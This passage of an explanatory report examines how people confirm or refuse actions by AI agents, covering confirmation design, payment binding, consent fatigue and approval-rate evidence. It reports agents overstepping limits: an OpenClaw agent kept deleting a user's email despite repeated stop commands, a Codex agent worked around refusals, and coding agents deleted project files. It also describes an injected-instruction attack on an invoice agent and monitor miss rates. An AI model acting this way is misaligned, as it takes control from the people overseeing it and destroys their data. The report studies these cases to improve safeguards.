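There seems to be no reliable count of forgotten grants that are still in force, for AI agents or for ordinary applications. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) identifies one reason they remain, which is that participants who had deleted an application from their phone believed this also ended its access to their Google account. RFC 7009 lets an application revoke its tokens when a user uninstalls it, but only if the developer has implemented this.

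The study recommends that Google limit access for unused applications, send reminders to review the list, and help users remove an application everywhere at once. Expiry after a period without use would work for an office suite that someone tried once, but less well for agents that run in the background. An agent that summarises the mailbox every morning uses its token daily, even if the grantor stopped reading the summaries months ago. The power to rebook a cancelled flight may go unused for months and still be wanted. For agents, a better test would be when the grantor last gave an instruction or opened a result. The agent's maker is more likely than the mail provider to know this, so the maker should send the reminder.

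### The inbox that an agent kept deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and told it not to act until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was too large for the model's context. The software compressed the earlier text to make room, a process called compaction, and lost her instruction. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

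When the agent began deleting mail, Yue wrote from her phone, "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept deleting. She ran to the computer where the agent was running and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, had to end all of its processes there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

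The confirmation step failed because it existed only as text in the model's context. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case to show that an instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary. If the software that carried out the deletions had required Yue's approval for each batch, losing the instruction would not have mattered.

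The stop command also failed, and compaction doesn't fully explain why, since Yue sent those messages after the deletions had begun. The application may have held them until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told others online she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed one.

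Ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model. A stop button should likewise make the software around the model refuse to carry out any more calls. The grantor should be able to press it from a phone. Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox might have been too slow. At 20 calls a minute, an agent can make 60 calls in three minutes, and one call may delete many messages, so even a 5-minute token could have lasted too long. A mail service could limit the loss by capping how many messages an agent may delete in an hour and keeping deleted messages recoverable for 30 days.

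## What a confirmation must show and bind

Confirmation is the person's yes or no to a particular action or plan. Summer Yue's agent skipped this step when it deleted her mail.

A person can know more when confirming an action than when giving the original consent. When the traveller first presses "Allow", nobody has chosen a flight. When the agent later asks whether to buy a $380 ticket, it can show the airline, date and price. A notification can contain the same details, but the agent acts without waiting for a reply. A later review covers what the agent has already done, so it prevents harm only if the person can still undo the action.

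Products can blur the difference between notification and confirmation. Suppose an agent displays "Booking this room in 60 seconds" above a cancel button. This is a notification with a chance to object, because the booking goes ahead even if the traveller never sees the message. With a real confirmation, the agent would book the room only if the traveller approved.

### When a yes counts

A yes is good evidence of what the grantor wants only under certain conditions:

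- The person can see what the action will actually do.
- They can refuse at a cost they can bear.
- They have enough time to decide.
- The software carries out the action they approved and no other.

The effect of a request can be hard to see. Suppose a coding agent asks to run `bash setup.sh`. The developer can read the whole request in a second, but it only starts a script, a file of further commands. The script might install a library, or it might also copy the developer's passwords to a stranger's server. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) asked software practitioners how they handle requests from agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 31.8% check the file that a request names, and 25.2% focus on the command or title.

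Displaying the script helps if it is short, but few people will read 400 lines before clicking. A summary by the agent is a weak substitute, because a malicious web page that supplied the script could also influence the summary. Some scripts download a second program when they run, so even a careful reader can't tell what will happen. In these cases, it is better to run the script in an isolated environment that contains no passwords or private files, because the developer can judge the limits of that environment without understanding every line of the script.

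Refusing becomes harder once the agent has committed the person to something. Suppose it has bought a non-refundable flight for $380 and now asks to book the last room near the conference for $240, which takes the trip $20 over budget. The traveller can refuse, but may then have nowhere to sleep. A yes at this point means only that they prefer spending $620 to wasting $380. The agent should have asked about the flight and the room together, before buying either. Refusing is also too hard if it ends the whole task and throws away an hour of work, so the software should let the agent carry on with whatever doesn't depend on the refused action.

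Time pressure can come from a seller's countdown or from the person's own work. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". Software can't move the deadline, but it can avoid adding to the pressure. If an airline holds a fare for five minutes while the traveller is in a meeting, the agent should let the fare expire. A traveller who would rather have the fare can authorise such purchases in advance, up to a limit.

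The action may also differ from its description. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched people use working agents and found this to be the most frequent error. In one trial, an agent listed a click on 4 July as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed that it had selected 9 July. A user who relied on the list would have approved the wrong date. The confirmation request should therefore come from the software that carries out the call, which has the actual date, and not from the model's account of what it is doing.

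### Tying the answer to the action

European payments law already requires many online payments to match what the payer approved. The rule, called dynamic linking, appears in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards for payment companies. The company must tell the payer the amount and the payee, then generate an authentication code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. If the traveller approves $210 for one hotel, the code won't work for $240 or for a different hotel.

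One code can also cover a batch of payments, as long as it is specific to the total and to the named payees. This comes close to approving an agent's whole plan, but it fixes less. When a traveller approves $590 for an airline and a hotel, the code must be specific to that sum and those two payees, but the rule doesn't require it to fix how the money is split or the dates of travel.

The rule does not require a particular technology. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, has explained that the payer's device does not have to compute the code. If the bank computes it, the payer depends on the bank's records to prove what they approved. The EU's member states adopted a package of new payments legislation on 29 October 2026, but its regulation will not apply until 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian agency report.

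A passkey can provide evidence that the bank couldn't produce alone. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published the third version of its passkey standard in August 2026. Under W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, logging in to a bank works like this:

1. The bank sends the browser a challenge, a random value that it will accept only once.
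2. The browser adds the address of the site that is asking.
3. The person touches the device that holds the passkey, or unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge and the address with the passkey's private key, and the bank checks the signature.

The challenge stops anyone from reusing an old signature. The address prevents the relay attack in Ellison's bank login example, because software, rather than the person, now checks which site is making the request.

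None of this shows the bank what the person thought they were paying for. The bank could put the payment details into the challenge, but W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) calls this a misuse of the field. Browsers also have no standard way to display what the challenge contains, so a traveller could touch the sensor to log in and unknowingly sign a payment. Secure Payment Confirmation, still a draft in July 2026, has the browser display the payment details and include them in the signed data. A malicious web page can't bypass the display. The FIDO Alliance points out that this also helps companies comply with dynamic linking, because the signature covers the merchant and the amount.

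WebAuthn distinguishes user presence from user verification. A presence test shows that somebody touched the device, possibly a colleague or a child. Verification, by fingerprint or PIN for example, shows that the person can unlock it. W3C warns that several people may share a device or know its PIN, in which case the service treats them as one user. Requiring a physical touch is particularly useful with agents, because a model that controls the browser can click "Confirm" but cannot touch the sensor.

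Neither test checks whether the user understood the prompt. The standard defines user consent as agreement that "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", and describes a touch or fingerprint as a common way to indicate it. Its introduction describes a login as proof of the user's "presence and consent". That claim is too strong under the standard's own definition, because a fingerprint reader can't detect whether anyone has read the screen.

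The same kind of binding works outside payments. When a person approves an email, the software can compute a fingerprint of the text, recipients and attachments, then compute it again just before sending. For `setup.sh`, it can fingerprint the command and the contents of the script. If the agent edits the script after approval, the fingerprints differ and the software has to ask again. But a script that downloads another program keeps the same fingerprint whatever it downloads. Binding ensures that people get what they approved, but this helps little if they couldn't tell what they were approving.

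### A harmless-looking attachment

A person may be unable to judge a request even when every detail in it is correct. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains injected instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. The problem is that the file's contents came from the raw invoices, which the agent copied several steps earlier.

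Their proposed approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, relies on a monitor outside the agent that records what the agent reads, copies and shares. When the agent makes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the file inherits the recorded history L of every input:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

This is deliberately cautious. A file with only the totals also descends from the raw rows, so the monitor has to check both what went into the file and how the agent made it. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a short statement of the combined effect, which here is that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent would send it to the auditor. The person can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the person still has to decide.

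Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on harmful requests and six on legitimate ones, for a total of 960. They measured workload with a standard questionnaire, on which a higher score means more effort.

| What the screen displayed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload |
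|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of arrangement. After statistical adjustment, people approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The experiment is too small to establish that the arrangement helps. The gap between the short description and either fuller screen is much larger, which suggests that an ordinary approval prompt leaves out information people need.

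People who saw the fuller ledger screen took about twice as long as those who saw the short description, reported more effort and turned down 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". If each of those clicks took 33 seconds of thought, the person would spend more than three minutes on confirmations for every minute the agent worked.

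Even with the ledger, people approved almost one harmful request in four. If an attacker can make five attempts and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.758⁵, or about 75%. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the ledger, so a short statement may be too compressed for those cases. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which probably kept people alert, and they may well do worse when only one request in a thousand is harmful.

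The volunteers also saw accurate statements, whereas a working monitor has to find the facts itself. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. It found 86% of those that built up over several steps, but only 64% when it could observe part of the agent's activity. A home computer is closer to this partial view, because no single program records every copy of a file.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs with malicious content, one test agent carried out 52 harmful actions with blocking off and 6 with it on. Blocking slightly reduced the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed, from 104 of 120 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software handle clear violations and asking the person when the monitor lacks evidence. This division is sensible, but the screen has the least to show the person when the monitor lacks evidence.

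### What practitioners weigh

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the patterns held more widely. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were comfortable with read-only requests. More than 80% were more willing to agree if the agent worked in an isolated environment, or if the request had clear bounds. Most were less willing if the request was to delete files (69.2%) or didn't fit the task (67.3%). 61.7% would never allow access to sensitive data, 58.9% to email or other personal information, and 56.1% to administrator rights.

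By that standard, most respondents would refuse the $600 trip at its first step, finding the invitation in the mailbox. But travellers may be less cautious than programmers, and the programmers may have overstated their own caution. Nobody observed them at work, and 47.7% believed that they read requests carefully.

The interviewees also cared about whether they could undo an action. One recovers from an agent's mistakes using backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project. Salerno and colleagues recommend including in a request whether the person can reverse the action and how. This improvement would take little work. A developer could judge a request to delete nine old branches much faster if it included a note that the hosting service keeps deleted branches for 30 days.

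Several interviewees had experienced overreach by agents that stayed within their permissions. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent also changed others. Another granted full permission and found extra files and an altered README, the page that introduces a project. A prompt asking whether the agent may edit files in the workspace can't prevent this, because the developer does want it to edit files there. A list of the files the agent is about to change might prevent it, since the developer would notice names from the wrong project.

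### What a no covers

Refusals are more ambiguous than approvals. One interviewee was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee thought it had worked around the refusals but couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set. Agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal, and people are often glad when they do.

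Salerno and colleagues propose letting people refuse either a single action or a whole approach. In their example, a user might forbid an agent to read a file of passwords, or forbid it to attempt anything that requires the password.

The narrow refusal is easy to enforce, because software can compare later calls with the one the person refused. A refusal of the whole approach is as hard to enforce as a purpose, because somebody has to translate it into limits. Suppose the traveller won't let the agent upload the mailbox to a service that summarises email. The agent could still paste the messages into a web form, which a rule against uploading wouldn't cover. To enforce the wider refusal, the software would have to block every route out of the mailbox for the rest of the task. It could ask one question, such as "Only this upload, or any sharing of your mail?", and apply the wider refusal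 until the traveller answers.

### When to ask

Asking before every step gives the person the most control, but it can take longer than doing the work by hand. If the agent asks only at the end, it avoids interruptions, but one early mistake may spoil everything after it. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, seven of eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One of them also objected to checking every step, saying "I'd rather do it myself."

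The participants dealt with errors in much the same way. They checked the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for choosing when to ask. If the person last verified step i and the software next asks after step j, the expected time to finish the task is

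T(i, j) = C + P₀ · V(j) + Σ Pₘ · [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time the person needs to confirm. P₀ is the probability that every step since i is right, and V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers each step m where the first error could have occurred, and Pₘ is the probability that it occurred there. If it did, the person spends time D finding the error and F explaining it, the agent spends R redoing steps m to j, and the task continues from the last correct step, m − 1. A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the j with the lowest total for each i.

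An agent might make a mistake in step 2 of a ten-step task in which each step takes 20 seconds. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. An extra check after step 5 reduces this to four steps, or 80 seconds. If the mistake is in step 9 instead, the agent redoes two steps either way, so the extra check saves it no work, though it still shortens the search for the error.

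In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checkpoints chosen by the formula cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

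Zhou and colleagues set the agent's accuracy at between 87.5% and 93% per step, based partly on trials of agents from 2025. A ten-step task goes wrong 65% of the time at 90% accuracy per step, and about 10% of the time at 99%. Agents have since improved greatly, so the same formula would now result in fewer checks.

The formula counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, which isn't true of a sent email or a non-refundable ticket. A person has to check such actions beforehand, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions. Their formula also assumes that people judge each checkpoint correctly, which looks optimistic given that people using the consent ledger approved a quarter of harmful requests. Someone who mistakenly approves a checkpoint can also be misled later, because they will start looking for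 the error after the point where it happened.

A person who approves the whole plan before the agent starts work can catch misunderstandings, such as the wrong city, but can't approve a price the agent hasn't found yet. Two confirmations would probably be enough for the trip: one for the dates, cities and rough cost, and another for the exact flight and room before the agent pays for either.

### How products ask

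Zhou and colleagues also tried tasks in nine agents in 2025. Most ran to the end without asking for confirmation, and those that paused needed something such as a login or payment details. Manus, a general-purpose agent, let people click on each past step to see a screenshot. ChatGPT Agent had a sliding bar for moving through the record and let users take over the screen. Browser Use, an agent that operates websites, only replayed screenshots. These features help with later review, but the person has to decide when to look. Six of the eight participants in the preliminary study said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over.

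Coding agents ask for confirmation more often. Salerno and colleagues report that GitHub's coding agent may save its work to a separate branch but can't push changes directly to the main branch. This boundary is well placed, because the agent can work without interruption while the main version stays unchanged. Their paper also cites Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and letting a model decide.

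Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also reduce repeated prompts by letting a person approve an action for a whole session or longer instead of just once. The longer approval is a new grant rather than a confirmation, because the person is agreeing to actions the agent hasn't chosen yet, and they may only have wanted to stop the prompts. The button for it should therefore come with the details any grant needs: which actions it covers, on which files or accounts, and when it expires.

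## Consent fatigue and the evidence for it

People with consent fatigue pay less attention to approval requests because they see so many similar ones. A developer who presses "don't ask again" just to get rid of a box that has appeared forty times in an afternoon is showing a sign of it. But a developer may also press it after thinking about what it permits. Even a well-designed confirmation screen doesn't protect people who have stopped looking at it. Fatigue is hard to prove, however, because a quick approval can have several other causes.

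### Other reasons for a quick yes

Habituation, which *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) defines as "decreased response to repeated stimulation", probably causes much of consent fatigue. When a warning looks like earlier ones, the brain matches it to a stored model and gives it less attention, without the person deciding to. People also habituate to things that have nothing to do with consent, such as a ticking clock. Habituation wears off at least partly after a rest, and changing the warning's appearance slows it down.

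By contrast, somebody tired from making hundreds of decisions since the morning may choose badly even on a kind of request they have never seen before. Changing the colour of the box wouldn't make them less tired.

Some people read the request but don't understand it, so they would approve a dangerous command even if it were the first of the day. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from the project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives the example of a website that wants access to the fonts on a user's computer. Few people would guess that the site could later recognise the computer by its particular list of fonts. People decide more sensibly about cameras and microphones because they know what a spy could do with them.

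Not reading requests can also be reasonable. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and each takes 20 seconds to read. A developer who read them all would spend about 56 hours for every harmful request caught. That time is well spent if it prevents a leak of the customer database, but not if the harm would take only a morning to repair.

Asking less often should reduce fatigue, but it doesn't help a person who can't read shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to control a computer.

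### Warnings before coding agents

People's habit of accepting prompts without reading them can carry over from one product to another. In 2010 Böhme and Köpsell showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. *Trained to accept?* reports that the more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three later experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, and finds that making the warnings look or work differently reduces the effect. People may therefore not read even an agent's first prompt, because it looks familiar.

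Early research on phones mostly found that people had not noticed or understood permission requests. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an application. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Among the 25 people observed, 42% didn't know that the permission list existed, so they are very unlikely to have ignored it out of fatigue. But 20% could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the list.

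Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted more than 25 million browser warnings in ordinary use and found them more effective than their reputation suggested. People clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about faulty certificates. Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error fastest, with half of the clicks coming within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates, which were rarer. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, which is plausible, but they didn't assign people to see more or fewer warnings, so other differences between the errors may have contributed.

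The field experiment by Vance and colleagues is better evidence, because it followed the same people for three weeks. They asked 102 students to install and rank three phone applications each weekday from an unfamiliar online store. Before starting, the students had to pass a quiz on four permissions they were told to refuse, such as permission to delete their photos. The store displayed some of these permissions at random. The students refused 87% of the risky applications at the start and 64% by the end. The figure fell to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

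Most rival explanations fit this result poorly. The students knew which permissions to refuse, and at the end they still rated their concern about those permissions at 6 out of 7 on average. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, too few to be exhausting. If they had learned from experience that the applications did no harm, the warning's appearance should not have mattered.

A rest of a day or more multiplied the odds of refusing a risky application by about 2.2. In the same statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds slightly, and about 29 more unchanging warnings cancelled the gain. The students saw that many in about six days, but a coding agent can produce 29 prompts in an hour.

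How often people agree to a cookie banner can depend heavily on its design. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website. Among visitors who submitted a choice on a banner listing categories of cookies, 0.16% accepted all of them when the boxes started empty and 83.55% when the site had already ticked them. Records from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other websites, had the same pattern on a larger scale, with 5.59% accepting from empty boxes and 98.84% from ticked ones. Of 61 people who explained why they had clicked on a banner, 44 said it annoyed them and 13 said they did it out of habit. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, warn that websites could design such dialogs to maximise agreement, even if visitors agree to more than they intended.

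Attackers exploit people's annoyance with repeated prompts. Many employers send a prompt to an employee's phone whenever someone logs in with the employee's password. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes thieves who use a stolen password to trigger hundreds of prompts in a short time, until the owner presses "accept" to stop them. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports Microsoft's finding that about 1% of users accept a simple prompt on the first try. Fatigue from repeated prompts can't explain those first acceptances. If every prompt had the same independent 1% chance of being accepted, a hundred prompts would lead to at least one acceptance about 63% of the time, even without fatigue.

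Microsoft's remedy is to make the user type a two-digit number from the login screen into the phone. The owner can't see the thief's screen and so doesn't know the number. This would help less with an agent, because the grantor can see the agent's screen and could copy the number without reading the command.

Legitimate prompts also take time. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people at a Californian university, found that approving a login by phone took nearly 8 seconds on average. An agent that asked for 100 such approvals a day would take about 13 minutes of a person's day, not counting any time spent reading a script.

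### What an approval rate can prove

Discussions of fatigue with agents often start from figures published by Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked before running commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presented a plan, however, users rejected 39%. These figures suggest the following argument:

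1. Users approve 97% of the agent's individual requests.
2. People who were reviewing the requests would refuse more than 3%.
3. The same product's users reject 39% of plans, so they are able and willing to say no.
4. Many approvals of individual requests therefore involve no real review.

The second premise is the weak one. Anthropic itself accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of those. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

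| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The rate is the same for a user who stops every dangerous request and one who stops none.

The rate also depends on whether the software saves a person's earlier choices, so it can change even when the person's behavior doesn't. Akhawe and Felt imagine somebody who heeds a warning about one website but visits another nine times despite its warnings. In Firefox, which saved such exceptions by default, this person would see two warnings and click through 50% of them. In Chrome, which did not, the same person would see ten and click through 90%. The rise in Claude Code's approval rate from 93% to 97% is similarly hard to interpret, because the agent, its users and the commands that trigger a prompt may all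 have changed.

The plans are more informative, but reviewing a plan is different from reviewing a command. A user may reject a plan because it is slow, ugly or aimed at the wrong feature, none of which makes it dangerous. Rejecting it also wastes little work, since the agent has not yet carried it out. The 39% figure is good evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would find fault with anything like 39% of commands if they read those too. Chromium's guidance treats a mixture of reasonable refusals and approvals as a sign that a prompt is useful, and by that test it is worth asking users to approve plans.

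A user who approves everything may still be supervising in another way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have shifted their attention from individual prompts to the work as a whole. This could be sensible when they can undo a mistake, but interrupting the agent after it has leaked a password doesn't reverse the leak.

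Asking people doesn't settle the matter either. For *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), researchers screened 16 users of AI agents before a study. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 admitted using "Always Allow" just to dismiss them, but this was a very small group. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), based on a preliminary study of 12 people, found that users can describe having supervised an agent less closely but may not notice it as it happens, so they may not be able to report reliably how often it does.

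In a better test, researchers would include a request that any attentive reader should refuse and record whether people refuse it. To isolate fatigue, they would also have to vary the number of earlier prompts. To rule out ignorance, they would show the same request on its own to similar people and ask whether it was safe.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's August article reports an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

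Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
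| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, about 5%. In these conditions, requiring both a tester and the reviewer to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and a person would have had to answer every prompt.

The testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat.

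This decline is the evidence for fatigue, and it is easy to confuse with the headline figure. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, which fatigue built up during the session can't explain. The testers may have arrived habituated by years of similar boxes, as the privacy tool's users did in 2010. They may not have understood the commands, although Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous. Or they may not have cared what happened to somebody else's test machine. Inattention alone can produce a refusal rate this low. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people rapidly dismissed a series of identical boxes, and only 14% noticed at once when the message changed.

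The evidence for the decline may be flawed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and they would have done worse at any point. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers the 5% refusal rate is based on, so it could reflect only a few refusals. The three-week phone experiment found a similar decline by following the same people over time, so fatigue is still the most likely explanation for at least part of the drop.

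The test environment is a larger problem for the 13.6% figure. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and their job was to get through the session. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, tested how much the risk of losing money affects whether people follow instructions in dialogs. Their 1,236 online participants earned a little money for each routine dialog they clicked through, but lost all their earnings so far if they ignored an instruction in an important one. This risk made people significantly more likely to follow the instructions, and a first loss briefly made them more careful, but they still habituated. The dialogs were also the participants'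 main task, whereas a developer wants to finish a program, so the study may overstate how attentive people would be at work.

Developers with their own projects at stake would therefore probably reject more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if they rejected three times as many, they would still approve about 59%, rising to about 85% after 50 prompts. The volunteers who used the consent ledger did much better than that, but they met harmful requests far more often than a developer would.

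Anthropic also had a product to justify, and so an interest in people doing badly. It published the experiment in the article that announced auto mode as the default for most subscribers. The results for the planted commands don't count harmless commands that the reviewer wrongly blocked, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere that auto mode misses some real cases of overreach, and it still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to working systems. These are good reasons for an independent group to repeat the experiment. They matter more for the comparison with the reviewer than for the finding about people, since 910 of 1,053 is not a marginal result.

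Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a working database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference can't be attributed to the approval method alone, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical. But the results do show that serious, unrequested harm happens in sessions where a person is approving the actions.

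### Ways out of the prompts

Many people stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It adds that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any use of an interpreter (a program, such as Python, that runs whatever code it receives). The interpreter rule also permits nearly everything in practice, because a Python program can delete files, send them to a stranger or start other programs.

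Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad; in the second, about 24% of all active users did. Either way, many people have a standing grant that they may think of as a small convenience.

According to the same report, 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. These figures are consistent with fatigue but don't prove it. A developer who runs an agent on a spare machine with no private files has little to fear and may have turned the prompts off after careful thought. Salerno and colleagues also list habit and pressure to deliver as reasons people keep approving, neither of which means that they trust the agent more.

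*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) documents some of the consequences, using 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Most came from GitHub, where developers discuss software faults. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its work.

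The study found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. Six reports involved both problems. One uninformative request was to run `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't show what the script does. In another, Codex showed the user a long shell script when it asked to change one word in a file. One option was to approve the request and not be asked again about the editing command it used.

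In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The user needed this exception for only one task, but it stayed in force afterwards, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. An exception that expired with the task would have prevented this.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Their reports are good evidence that the prompts are uninformative, since anyone can look at a prompt and see what it leaves out. They are weaker evidence of people's motives, because a report that automatic approval was on rarely establishes why.

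The reports also can't show how dangerous automatic approval is. About 28% of them involved it. If agents ran without prompts in about a quarter of all sessions, as Claude Code did in 2026, roughly a quarter of accidents would involve automatic approval even if prompts prevented nothing. This comparison is very rough, because the reports cover other products and earlier years, and people mostly publish disasters and seldom report the cases where a prompt saved their files.

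### What a tired yes is worth

When a log shows that a person approved an action, the approval can be evidence that the action was safe or wanted, and it can also make the person answerable for the result. Fatigue weakens these two functions to different degrees.

An auditor who finds a tired person's approval in the log learns almost nothing about whether the action was safe. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 requests are dangerous and people approve practically all the safe ones. If they also approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's experiment, about 8.6 in every 10,000 approved requests are dangerous. For approvals that come after 50 other prompts, the figure is about 9.5.

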